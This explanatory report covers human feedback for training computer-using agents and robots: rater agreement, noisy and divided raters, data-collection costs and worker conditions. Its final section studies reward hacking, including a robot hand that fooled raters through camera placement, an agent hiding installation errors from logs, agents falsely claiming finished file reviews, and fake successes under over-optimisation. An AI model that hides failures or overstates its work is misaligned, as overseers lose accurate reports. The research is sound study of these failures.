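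Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, reported agreement on whether computer-using agents had fully completed long office tasks. The annotators were graduate students in AI. For three agents, a second annotator independently labelled 30% of the attempts, and a third settled any disagreement. The last column below is calculated from the other two:

| Agent | Agreement | κ | Implied chance agreement |
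|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 | 81% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 | 53% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 | 90% |

OpenCUA-72B has the highest raw agreement but not the highest κ. It completed only about 5% of the tasks, so a rater who always answered "failure" would have matched a careful one about 95% of the time. The agreement figures cover only the verdict on each attempt as a whole. The annotators also marked which step caused each failure, which is probably harder to agree on.

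Hu and colleagues then compared the verdicts of an automatic judge, GPT 5.6-Terra, with human verdicts on 245 further attempts. The people and the model each passed 29 attempts, so both gave the same success rate, but they agreed on only 22 of those passes. People had failed about a quarter of the attempts that the model passed, which a comparison of totals alone would not show.

Agreement can also look better than it is if the raters share a starting point. In *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled each of 1,184 failed attempts by coding agents, including when the decisive error happened and what caused it. Their agreement (κ) ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 on the main labels, which is high for such difficult questions. But both people started from the same draft, written by Claude Opus 4.6, and checked it against the recording, so a plausible mistake in the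 draft that both accepted would count as agreement.

### What three raters and a review can catch

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) labelled their data more carefully than most. They were building a test for automatic judges of computer-using agents, so the human verdicts had to be more reliable than the judges'. Three people independently labelled each of 1,128 attempts after reading every screenshot, thought and action, and had to give written reasons. Under an explicit rule, a correct answer counted as a failure if the agent had guessed it instead of finding it in the environment.

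All three agreed on 75% of the attempts. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the other 282 and decided the verdict without automatically siding with the majority. The team discarded 109 attempts because of remaining quality problems and kept 1,019. By comparison, Lù and colleagues discarded 38% of the intended successes in AgentHorizon.

On average, any two of the three raters agreed 83.3% of the time. Sun and colleagues also report a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797. Alpha is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters. With only two possible verdicts, the ordinary formula gives at most about 0.67 at this level of agreement, so the calibration makes a large difference. The 75% is easier to interpret.

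Senior reviewers still found errors when they re-examined 373 attempts as candidates for a harder version of the test. They found that 18, or about 5%, had the wrong verdict. The error rate in the full set is probably lower, because the original raters had disagreed on most of the attempts in the harder version. Senior reviewers generally didn't check unanimous verdicts, so a mistake that all three raters made could easily have remained.

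Judging how a robot moves may be harder still. In an experiment in *RIME*, described below, five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a simulated one-legged robot learning to do backflips. They were told only the goal. Their choices disagreed with a reward formula written by experts nearly 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The formula is only one definition of a good backflip, though, so some of the disagreements may reflect different standards rather than mistakes.

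### Simulating unreliable raters

Researchers can measure the effect of errors more precisely by simulating the raters. They take a task with a known reward, generate choices from it, add errors and see how well the trained agent scores on the original reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of such raters, starting from the Bradley-Terry formula with one added setting, β:

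P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂))),

where R₁ and R₂ are the clips' true total rewards and β measures how consistently the rater picks the better one. If clip 1 is better by one point, the rater chooses it 73% of the time when β is 1, as in the original formula, but 55% when β is 0.2 and 95% when β is 3. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the rater becomes perfectly consistent. For any positive β, people choose the better clip more often than not, and they make most of their errors when the clips are close.

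The other simulated raters each depart from perfect consistency in one way:

- One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the choice is.
- One skips the pair if both clips are poor.
- One calls the clips equal if their rewards are close.
- One is short-sighted and gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. In a 50-step clip, the last seven steps then carry just over half the weight.

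Lee and colleagues found that wrong answers often made two training methods, including PEBBLE, perform much worse. Skipping pairs and declaring ties did little harm. On a hard task, teaching a four-legged robot to walk, they were more useful than a correct choice for every pair.

*RIME* (2024) gives figures for PEBBLE with the same kinds of rater, and raises the error rate to 30%. The two walking tasks have a maximum score of 1,000, and the other two columns are success rates:

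| Simulated rater | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Press a button | Use a hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Declares ties | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skips poor pairs | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

Many of the differences among the top four rows are small compared with the variation between training runs. The bottom row is clearly worse, even though the rater who was wrong 30% of the time gave at least twice the standard number of labels the paper used for low error rates. Raters should therefore be able to answer "equal" or "can't tell", because they may give a wrong label if forced to choose when unsure.

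### How many extra labels errors cost

Random errors weaken the signal without reversing it. If a share ε of answers are flipped at random and a share p of the correct answers favour clip 1, the observed share is

½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

With 30% errors, an 80% majority shrinks to 62%, so its lead over an even split falls from 30 points to 12, or 0.4 times its original size. Random variation in a share falls with the square root of the number of answers, so it takes about six times as many answers (1/0.4²) to see the smaller lead as clearly. With 10% errors, it takes about 1.6 times as many answers, and with 40% errors, 25 times as many.

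The experiments in *RIME* are broadly consistent with this. They test a training method of the same name, designed to tolerate errors. At a 30% error rate, doubling the number of labels raised its two-legged walking score from 493 to 741 and its success at pressing a button from 38.8% to 80.0%. With 10% errors and the original number of labels, the results were 909 and 99.9%, so doubling the labels recovered much, but not all, of the performance lost to the higher error rate.

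RIME uses its own reward model to identify suspect labels. It ignores labels that the model rates as moderately unlikely, using a threshold that starts lenient and becomes stricter, and reverses any label to which the model gives a probability below 0.1%. When 30% of the labels were wrong, RIME succeeded with the hammer 59% of the time, compared with 9% for PEBBLE. The simulated robot learned to do several backflips in a row from 100 of the students' comparisons.

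This kind of filter is suited to random mistakes. If most raters make the same mistake, the reward model will learn it, and the filter may then discard or reverse the few correct labels. It could do the same to labels from people who want something different from the majority.

### When people want different things

Suppose 100 households use the same robot to clear the table. Seventy want it to work fast, and thirty want it to handle the dishes gently. Everyone answers consistently, so 70% of the pooled choices favour the fast attempt. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favour of speed.

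The reward model still reflects the minority's preference, because the gap between the rewards for the two behaviours would be much larger without their labels. But reinforcement learning trains the robot towards the behaviour with the highest reward, which is working fast. The robot therefore works fast in all 100 homes, including the 30 where people asked for the opposite. More labels from the same households would only confirm that 70% of them prefer fast work.

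The pooled data would look the same if all 100 households mildly preferred speed and each chose it 70% of the time. To distinguish the two cases, a team has to record who gave each label and ask the same people more than once. Even then, comparisons do not measure how much each outcome matters to a household. Gentle handling might be better overall if the majority would hardly notice a slower robot but the minority would lose their dishes.

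Training a separate policy for every user avoids the pooling problem but creates others. Each person gives few labels, and somebody has to test every policy. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of powered exoskeletons, which US regulators treat as medical devices that need software validation and clinical evaluation. In July 2026 they proposed a compromise called PREC, which learns a small number of policies and assigns each user to one:

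1. A network learns to predict how the robot's state will change, using everyone's recordings but none of their labels. This gives all the reward models a shared description of movement.
2. The team chooses the number of groups and starts a reward model for each.
3. The software assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's labels.
4. Each reward model trains on its own group's labels. Labels from everyone else count too, but with a weight of only 0.05, which stops a very small group's model from fitting a handful of labels too closely.
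5. The software repeats steps 3 and 4, then trains one policy for each group.

In the table-clearing example, two groups would be enough to give one policy for speed and one for gentleness.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking robots with 30 simulated users, who gave different weights to qualities such as stability and energy efficiency. Each user labelled 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. With accurate labels, three or five policies gave higher average satisfaction than one pooled policy or a separate policy for each user, both across all users and among the least satisfied 30%. These results largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

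Assigning users to groups and learning rewards together seems important. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 on a standard measure of how well the groups separate, where 1 is best. The strongest alternative, which estimated each user's preferences first and grouped users afterwards, scored 0.27, even though it had direct access to the qualities users cared about.

All the users were simulated, with fixed preferences that were simple mixtures of three qualities. Real users may change their minds or care about something the recordings do not show. The software also cannot distinguish a group with unusual wishes from one that consistently misunderstands the task, because in both cases the labels agree within the group and differ from everyone else's, so someone has to ask the users which it is.

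### A checking procedure

A team can look for all four problems with a fairly small amount of extra labelling:

1. **Write down rules for awkward cases.** Before labelling starts, raters need to know whether a correct guess counts as success, or a good fold that took too long. Sun and colleagues' rule about guessed answers is a good model.
2. **Label a sample twice.** Two people should judge the same attempts independently, without seeing each other's answers or a shared draft. The sample should cover every type of task. With 200 attempts and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The team should report κ as well as raw agreement.
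3. **Plant cases with known answers.** These can be attempts that a script has checked or failures that the team staged, and they should include faults that are easy to overlook. They can reveal a mistake that all the raters share, which agreement cannot. Twenty cases per rater are enough to find someone who is guessing but not to rank good raters, because a score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 99%.
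4. **Compare raters with each other and with themselves.** The team should show each rater a few attempts again after some time. Raters who contradict their own earlier answers are probably careless or unsure. Those who repeat their answers but differ from everyone else may have a different standard, or may have noticed something the others missed.
5. **Review disputes by discussion.** Experienced reviewers should look at the attempt and the raters' reasons, and decide what kind of disagreement it is. They can correct a slip, and an unclear rule needs rewriting. If people really want different things, the team should keep both labels and the identity of each rater.

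Reviewers should also record what they discard and why. Disputed attempts are often the hard ones, so removing them makes raters look more reliable than they would be on new work. Even careful raters will misjudge a planted case if the recording does not show what happened, for example because the gripper hides the object. The team then needs another camera or a physical check.

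## Working out what the feedback will cost

An "hour of training data" can mean an hour of paid work, an hour of raw recording, or an hour of recording that passed inspection. One Chinese company pays its collectors for eight-hour shifts and expects at least three usable hours of recordings from each, according to interviews in TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026). At 120 yuan a shift (about $18), the worker earns 15 yuan an hour, but a usable hour can cost the company 40 yuan in wages. A budget should therefore start from the usable hours the agent needs and work back to the paid hours required.

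### The parts of the bill

The main costs are operators' time, equipment, resets, review, processing and discarded recordings. Most published figures come from job adverts, journalists and companies with something to sell, so they are better for rough comparisons than for precise planning.

Operators' pay depends mainly on the country. Tallo's job advert *Robot Operator* offers $25 an hour in San Francisco. In July 2026, the humanoid robot company Figure offered $54,080 to $62,400 a year in Los Angeles (*Humanoid Robot Operator*, 2026), or $26 to $30 an hour for a 40-hour week. Another Figure advert offers $40 an hour in San Jose. *From chopping vegetables to folding clothes, Indian workers are teaching AI-powered robots* (Devadasan, 2026) reports that a woman in Chennai, India, earns about 250 rupees ($3) an hour filming herself doing chores. The Chinese rate for similar work is also about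 $3. Production-line workers in Africa and Latin America get $1.50, according to a partner in one data company interviewed for *给人形机器人当老师，撑起一个百亿市场* (Gao Ze, 2026).

Equipment costs far more if the work needs a robot. *AoE* (Yang, 2026), a paper on recording with ordinary phones, puts the equipment for one person at over $50,000 for teleoperation, over $2,000 for wearable sensors and $300 to $800 for a hand-held gripper.

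Resets can double the labour. ResumeGeni's *Robot Teleoperator* (2026), an advert for a job in San Francisco, describes two people working with each robot. One operates it while the other watches the video feeds and manages resets, and they swap during the shift.

Review can take longer than recording. For the AgentHorizon test of automatic judges, reviewers spent 212.5 hours checking 850 recordings against the wrong instruction, or 15 minutes each. Lù and colleagues' recordings totalled 166 hours, an average of just under 12 minutes each.

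The cost of discarded data is the hardest to predict. Gao Ze reports that usually less than 30% of crowdsourced robot-training data is usable, because people stage the scene, move incorrectly or let their hands leave the frame. One company raised its usable share to about 80% by sending collectors to work on site and inspecting their recordings in three stages. If an hour of recording costs 20 yuan in wages, a usable hour costs 67 yuan when 30% is usable and 25 yuan when 80% is. A technical mistake can ruin more data than a careless worker does, and the head of one Chinese team told TMTPost that a single wrong setting had made several hundred hours of recordings worthless.

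Some companies pass the cost of discards on to the workers. The Chinese data company Mifeng pays a base rate of 20 yuan per usable hour, Yi (2026) reports in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, an article for the business site Huxiu. Daily bonuses can raise this to 45 yuan, but workers pay 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent the equipment. Someone who records three usable hours in a day at the base rate would earn 60 yuan and keep 21 to 41 after paying the rental.

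### What an hour of video costs to prepare

Raw video needs cleaning, labelling and conversion into hand movements before a robot can learn from it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) reports one unnamed industry expert's estimate, given to the newsletter ChinaTalk, that this preparation costs 500 to 700 yuan an hour, compared with about 100 yuan to capture the video. EconoTimes gives no breakdown of the work the estimate covers.

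The estimate of at least 600 yuan an hour for capture and preparation is hard to reconcile with market prices. Yi reports that data recorded without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, so a seller with those costs would lose at least 300 yuan on every hour. The two figures are probably for different products. Some customers specify the lighting, background and movements, and may demand exclusive rights, which prevent the vendor from reselling the footage. Footage with little processing should be much cheaper to supply.

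Robot recordings cost more, selling for 500 to 1,000 yuan (roughly $75 to $150) an hour in China. In California, the data company Encord charges up to $1,000, according to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026). Expensive data is not always useful. Robot makers told Yicai Global, in *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026), that purchased data varied in quality and that collection centres lacked the complexity of real factories.

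### How large the collections are

Companies often count their robot recordings in clips rather than in hours, which makes the datasets look larger than they are. AgiBot World, a dataset from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, has 1,001,552 clips but only 2,976 hours of recordings, an average of 10.7 seconds per clip. The newsletter article *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026) uses that average to convert other clip counts into hours, including the Google DeepMind figure below.

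| Collection | Type of data | Hours | Robots or devices | People | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's robot fleet | Robot | About 390 | 13 robots | – | 17 months |
| AgiBot World | Robot | 2,976 | About 100 robots | At least one per robot | About 9 months |
| EgoScale | Human video | 20,854 | – | – | – |
| Nvidia's GR00T 2 | Human video | Over 400,000 | – | – | – |
| Mifeng, by August 2026 | Recorded without robots | Over 1 million | 20,000 sets made | – | – |
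| Micro1 | Human video | Over 160,000 a month | – | About 4,000 | Continuing |
| JD.com's plan | Human video | 10 million | – | Up to 600,000 | 2 years |

Dashes mark missing figures. The staffing and timing figures for AgiBot World are for AgiBot's main collection site and assume that the dataset contains most of what the site had recorded by mid-2025. Open X-Embodiment has no row because it combines recordings from many projects.

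The GR00T 2 figures come from Yi, who reports that the human video raised average progress on 72 tasks from 50% to 70%. Huxiu also gives Mifeng's total. The Micro1 figures come from Humanoid.guide's *Human video data emerges as key to training humanoid robots*, and Rest of World describes JD.com's plan.

The human video collections are far larger because contributors can fit the work around other activities. Micro1's contributors record an average of 40 hours a month each, and JD.com's plan would need only about 17 hours from each participant over two years. But these hours are not equivalent to hours of robot data, because video does not record force or touch.

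### Why a robot-hour is expensive

*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* estimates how much usable data one robot produces in a day. A journalist who visited AgiBot's site in June 2025 found that one station recorded about 200 clips a day, or 36 minutes of data. The whole site had averaged about 3,700 clips a day since it opened, which is 6.6 minutes of data a day for each of 100 robots.

The operator is at work for 7.5 to 9.5 hours either way, and the robot ages whether or not it is recording. The article assumes wages of 21 to 26 yuan an hour and a robot that costs 308,100 yuan and lasts three years. The cost of one usable hour is then:

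| | Busy station, 36 minutes a day | Site average, 6.6 minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 265–416 yuan | 1,431–2,244 yuan |
| Robot | 473 yuan | 2,555 yuan |
| Total | About 740–890 yuan | About 3,990–4,800 yuan |

The higher estimate is probably too high, since the average includes the site's first months, when AgiBot may have had fewer robots. Even the busy station costs about as much to run as its data sells for, not counting the building, labelling or inspection. The article concludes that selling robots to data centres is currently a safer business than running the centres.

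### A budget for computer-use recordings

A computer-use budget can start from AgentHorizon's 166 hours of recording and 212.5 hours of checking the recordings against the wrong instruction. If checking them against the right instruction took just as long, the total is 591 hours, or 3.6 hours of labour for every recorded hour.

This leaves out inventing the tasks, repeating failed takes and settling disputes. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the human work behind each task in the original OSWorld at 4.4 hours, though the tasks typically take only 10 to 15 steps. At that rate, 850 recordings would need 3,740 hours, or about 23 hours of labour for every recorded hour. The OSWorld figure probably includes writing the scripts that check each result, which a team recording demonstrations could skip, but AgentHorizon's recordings are also much longer than OSWorld's tasks.

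The cost ranges in *AgentSynth* work out at wages of $2 to $25 an hour. Applying them gives:

| Labour | At $2 an hour | At $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and checking only, 591 hours | $1,180 | $14,800 |
| Everything, at 4.4 hours per recording | $7,480 | $93,500 |

The wage changes the estimate most, by a factor of 12.5, compared with about six for the amount of work. A team that has already decided where to hire faces a much narrower range of wages, so its main uncertainty is how much work goes into each recording. Discarded recordings raise the cost further. Lù and colleagues kept only 523 of their 850 intended successes, and at that rate the highest estimate would rise from $110 per recording to $179 per usable demonstration. A team collecting training data could probably accept more doubtful cases than one building a test, and so discard fewer recordings.

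### A budget for one round of robot practice

The box-assembly experiment with RECAP had 960 attempts in each round, with a limit of 600 seconds per attempt. That is at most 160 hours of robot time. If one person stays with the robot throughout and earns $25 an hour, the labour costs $4,000. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | Hours of labour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | $4,000 |
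| The wage is $40 | 160 | $6,400 |
| Two people staff the robot | 320 | $8,000 |
| The robot is active for half of each shift | 320 | $8,000 |
| The robot is active for 36 minutes of a 7.5-hour shift | 2,000 | $50,000 |
| The robot is active for 6.6 minutes of a 7.5-hour shift | 10,900 | $273,000 |

The share of paid time in which the robot is active affects the cost far more than the American wage or the number of people. The last two rows use AgiBot's figures and are too pessimistic for RECAP, because AgiBot counts only demonstrations that pass inspection, while RECAP also learns from failures. But a loose cable or a slow reset costs money in either case. The team should time a normal day, including breakdowns, before it multiplies any figure by the number of attempts.

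Equipment is a minor cost if the robot is used regularly. A $50,000 set-up that lasts three years costs about $46 a day, or roughly $1,000 for the 21 shifts that 160 hours would take. The estimate excludes engineers, computing and the demonstrations that came before the practice.

### The people who do the work

In the United States, the work is like a repetitive factory job that takes some skill. Fernando Flores, an operator at Encord, can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee, and he told the Miami Herald that the repetition "can cause some discomfort". He deletes the recording when the coffee spills. He disagrees that the job is mindless, because he has to keep inventing new arrangements of the mug and the counter. Tallo advertises for people who can stand for eight-hour shifts, some of which run from midnight to 8 a.m. Figure's job in Los Angeles starts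 as a contract and is meant to become permanent.

Chinese collectors describe similar strain for much less money. A 22-year-old in Shanxi told TMTPost that lifting two grippers all day left their shoulders, wrists and neck sore. Many colleagues left within two weeks, and this worker quit after a month. A former recruiter in Chongqing earns about 5,000 yuan a month filming housework at home. One of her tasks, making a bed, takes about three minutes, and she has to record it 50 times to fill a day's quota. Her camera makes her dizzy, but she values the flexible hours and the social insurance. An operator in Beijing finds the work dull but enjoys it, and was proud to see a robot fold towels after training on recordings that included their own.

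High turnover can also lower the quality of the data. The Shanxi company cut its training from two days to one and expected newcomers to work at an experienced collector's pace. Robots can also pick up operators' habits. The Beijing operator sometimes accidentally closed the gripper on nothing, and the trained robot's gripper twitched in the same way. Gao Ze describes collectors who blew on their tea before drinking it, after which the robot paused over every cup, even empty ones.

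Consent is weakest in factories, where the employer decides. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in the Indian city of Karur, had worn a camera three times when a reporter told her what it was for. "Nobody told me anything about it," she says in NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). She earns $90 a month for a six-day week, or about 40 cents an hour. Astha Kapoor, who studies technology's effects on people, told NPR the practice was exploitation. At a Chinese garment factory Yi describes, workers get an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera, which is an improvement, but they know little about where the video goes, so their consent is still not informed.

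Companies play down the risk that the robots will replace these workers. Ravi Shankar, who runs the data company Objectways in Karur, told NPR that robots would cost more than people in India, and that his Indian clients want them for jobs they struggle to fill, such as tapping rubber trees. His claim about cost is consistent with figures from Gao Ze's source at the data company, who puts the running cost of a trained robot arm at $13 to $15 an hour. That is far more than Kirubakaran earns, but about half of what the source says factory labour costs in Europe and the United States. Robots trained on footage of Indian workers may therefore threaten jobs in richer countries first.

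Other companies openly promote replacing workers. A data supplier in the Chinese city of Dongguan told Rest of World that he persuades reluctant factory owners partly by promising that trained robots will one day work in their factories. The Chongqing collector expects this to take so long that she doesn't need to worry, and she sees the job as temporary anyway.

### Ways to need fewer people

For computer use, models can generate both the tasks and the recordings. In AgentSynth, one model proposes a simple task, such as finding a file, and an agent attempts it in at most ten steps. Another model checks the screenshots. If the agent completed only part of the task, a further model rewrites the description to match what the agent did. AgentSynth then proposes a follow-up task that starts from the current screen. After several rounds, it combines the short tasks into one instruction, so the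 full recording can be 40 to 60 steps long though the agent never had to plan that far ahead.

Each trajectory costs about $0.60, compared with $8.80 to $110 for the human work behind an OSWorld task. Human reviewers of 100 results judged 91% of the tasks feasible and realistic, and agreed with the automatic verdict 88% of the time. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues altered successful attempts to just miss the goal, for example by saving a file under almost the right name. The checker still accepted 12% of these.

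Having people review every trajectory would remove most of the saving. Fifteen minutes of a reviewer's time at $25 an hour costs $6.25, ten times as much as the trajectory, although these trajectories are shorter than AgentHorizon's and should take less time to check. Reviewing one in ten would about double the price. Generating the data also requires an agent that can already complete every short task.

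Robots can practise in simulation, without operators or resets. In July 2026, World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* reported that policies trained entirely in simulation had transferred directly to several kinds of real robot and task. That same month, an engineer at a robotics start-up told Gao Ze that such policies perform badly on real robots, because simulators slightly misrepresent friction, lighting and the way objects bend. Both could be right about different tasks, so a team should test its own task on a real robot before it cancels the operators' shifts.

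Agents can also take over much of the work of running robot experiments. In ENPIRE, a project by Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, coding agents repeatedly have robots reset the workspace, attempt the task and check the result, and then improve the method. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* reports success rates of up to 99% on difficult tasks with a fleet of eight robots. People still help the agent set up the safety limits, the automatic reset and the success check at the start. This approach could cut the largest cost in the robot budget, the hours when somebody is on duty but the robot is idle. The robot must be able to restore the scene by itself, which is easier with a block on a table than with spilled coffee.

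For now, many companies mix cheap data with expensive robot data. Gao Ze reports that about 80% of the data large Chinese firms use is human video and other data recorded without a robot, which they use for general training. The other 20% is robot data, which they use to refine particular tasks. The Shenzhen company X Square Robot has customers share the cost by charging 149 yuan for a three-hour home visit, during which its robot collects data while doing chores. In one visit that Rest of World describes, the robot took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing, and a housekeeper who came with it did most of the work.

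Once the robots are trained, people still have to repair them, check samples of the automatic verdicts and step in when one gets stuck. Encord's co-founder Ulrik Hansen expects hundreds of remote operators to handle such cases from a centre in California, and expects the work to move to cheaper places once the common problems are known. In June 2026, the San Francisco company Gatsby cleaned an American home with a humanoid robot whose operator was in Mexico.

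## When the agent scores well without doing what people wanted

However much a team spends on feedback, its agent may learn to earn high scores in ways that nobody wanted. This can happen for three reasons, and each calls for a different repair:

- Rater error: people misjudged the agent's behaviour.
- Reward model error: people judged correctly, but the reward model generalised wrongly from their judgements.
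- Goal misgeneralisation: the reward was right in training, but the policy learned another goal that earned the same reward there.

To find out which it is, a team can have raters judge recordings of the unwanted behaviour under the usual conditions, score the same recordings with the reward model, and have someone with full access to the result check what really happened.

| Cause | Full inspection | Usual rating | Reward |
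|---|---|---|---|
| Rater error | Bad | Good | High |
| Reward model error | Bad | Bad | High |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Bad | Bad | Low |

A badly written reward rule, as in Cursor's two cases, produces the same pattern as a reward model error, and the two can occur together.

### Raters who cannot see enough

The best-known rater error comes from the work that led to Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The raters approved, and training made this behaviour more common. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes fixing this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

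Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assumed that the rater sees only part of what happens, such as a log file, and estimates the rest. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns how good each attempt looks to the rater, and reinforcement learning finds the policy that looks best.

One of their examples is an agent that installs graphics software and can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 4 points, a failure with a visible error is worth −6, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −8 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Not installing the software is worth 0, and half of all installations fail.

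The log reports every success, but it contains nothing if the agent did not try or if it hid an error. The rater thinks there is a 25% chance that an empty log hides a failure, and so values it at 0.25 × (−8) = −2. The average values are then:

| What the agent does | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the software alone | 0 | −2 |
| Installs it and shows errors | ½ × 4 + ½ × (−6) = −1 | −1 |
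| Installs it and hides errors | ½ × 4 + ½ × (−8) = −2 | ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1 |

The rater ranks the worst choice highest and the best choice lowest, so training teaches the agent to hide errors instead of avoiding them. A more suspicious rater would not fix this. If the rater thought that more than 75% of empty logs hid a failure, installing the software and showing errors would look best, but not installing it would still be better.

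Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not actually the best, at least one of two faults must appear, provided that the same events always produce the same record. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better because raters overestimate its work. In overjustification, the agent does worse work to stop raters from underestimating it. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to deceive.

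The reports that current agents write on their own work can mislead raters, as the camera angle did in 2017. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on reviewing large collections of files. When the agents had not finished, they explicitly claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time and failed to disclose that it was incomplete another 27.5% of the time. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the files claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of them.

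A rater who sees only the agent's report may prefer a false claim that the task is complete to an honest admission that it isn't. The paper did not test whether this preference causes overclaiming, but it notes that OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

Automatic judges have a similar weakness. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges of computer-using agents and found that the judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. The judges often accepted failed attempts that the agent had declared successful. On the 284 hardest attempts, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%.

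### Giving the rater more to see

Showing raters more helps when it includes the fact they were missing. The white lines did this for the robot hand. In the software example, the rater would only need to see which commands the agent ran. The rater could then tell that an empty log after an attempted installation meant a hidden failure, and the true and apparent values would match.

Deciding what to show a judge is harder for a long computer task. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that checking only the final screen is a coarse test. Using every screenshot takes so much memory that developers often have to reduce the images, which can remove the decisive detail. Tools for searching the recording don't reliably help either. In Lù and colleagues' tests, they made GPT-5.5 a better judge but Qwen 3.6 27B a worse one.

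The agent can also gather the evidence itself. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes SmartSnap, which trains an agent to do a task and select screenshots that prove it did. This gives the judge less to review, but the agent could presumably learn to leave out evidence against it.

If raters can't see more, the training software can adjust for what they missed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where the standard method had failed. The adjusted method produced the best policy in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. The software had to be told what the rater would believe after seeing each possible record, which would be very hard to establish for real people. Even that information may not be enough, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. Researchers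 therefore can't tell from raters' choices how much they object to the hiding.

### Accurate reward models that produce bad behaviour

Correct judgements can still produce a faulty reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated preference comparisons from a known true reward, so there were no rater errors. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons, then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another set on the true reward.

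| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The bad policies scored higher than the good ones under the learned rewards, so the fault was in the rewards and not in the reinforcement learning, which had worked as intended.

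The feeding task shows how this happens. Let y be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, in centimetres. A sensible reward is −|y|, which is highest at the mouth. The reward model had learned something closer to −y:

| Spoon position | y | Sensible reward, −\|y\| | Learned reward, −y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind the mouth | −10 | −10 | 10 |

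In most of the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from the front, where both formulas rank the attempts identically. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, because the learned reward kept rising in that direction.

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. Faster movement had been slightly correlated with higher reward in the recordings, and the robot spun far faster than any movement recorded there.

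These errors resemble causal confusion in copying, but reinforcement learning makes them worse because it trains the agent towards whatever the reward model overrates. Testing the reward model on more recordings of the same kind won't reveal the problem. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the comparisons, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

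A reward model that lacks information can also cause the problem. In one version of the feeding task, the reward model had no data on the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time. A robot trained with the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it also lacked data on the food.

### Why quality rises and then falls

A faulty reward can be useful for a while. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how long this lasts with language models. Human labels would have been too expensive, so the study treated a large reward model's score as true quality. It trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the large model's comparisons, then trained a language model to score well on the smaller ones. True quality rose at first but later fell, even as the score used in training kept rising,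 a pattern called over-optimisation.

A simple example shows why. Suppose 79% of an agent's attempts are plain failures, 20% are successes and 1% are fakes that only look successful. The reward model scores them 0, 2 and 3. In theory, if training rewards high scores but penalises moving away from the starting policy, the share of each kind of attempt becomes proportional to

(starting share) × exp(λ × score),

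where λ is the strength of the optimisation. The shares change as follows:

| λ | Plain failures | Successes | Fakes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 32% | 60% | 8% | 1.44 |
| 2 | 5% | 69% | 26% | 2.16 |
| 4 | Under 0.1% | 27% | 73% | 2.73 |

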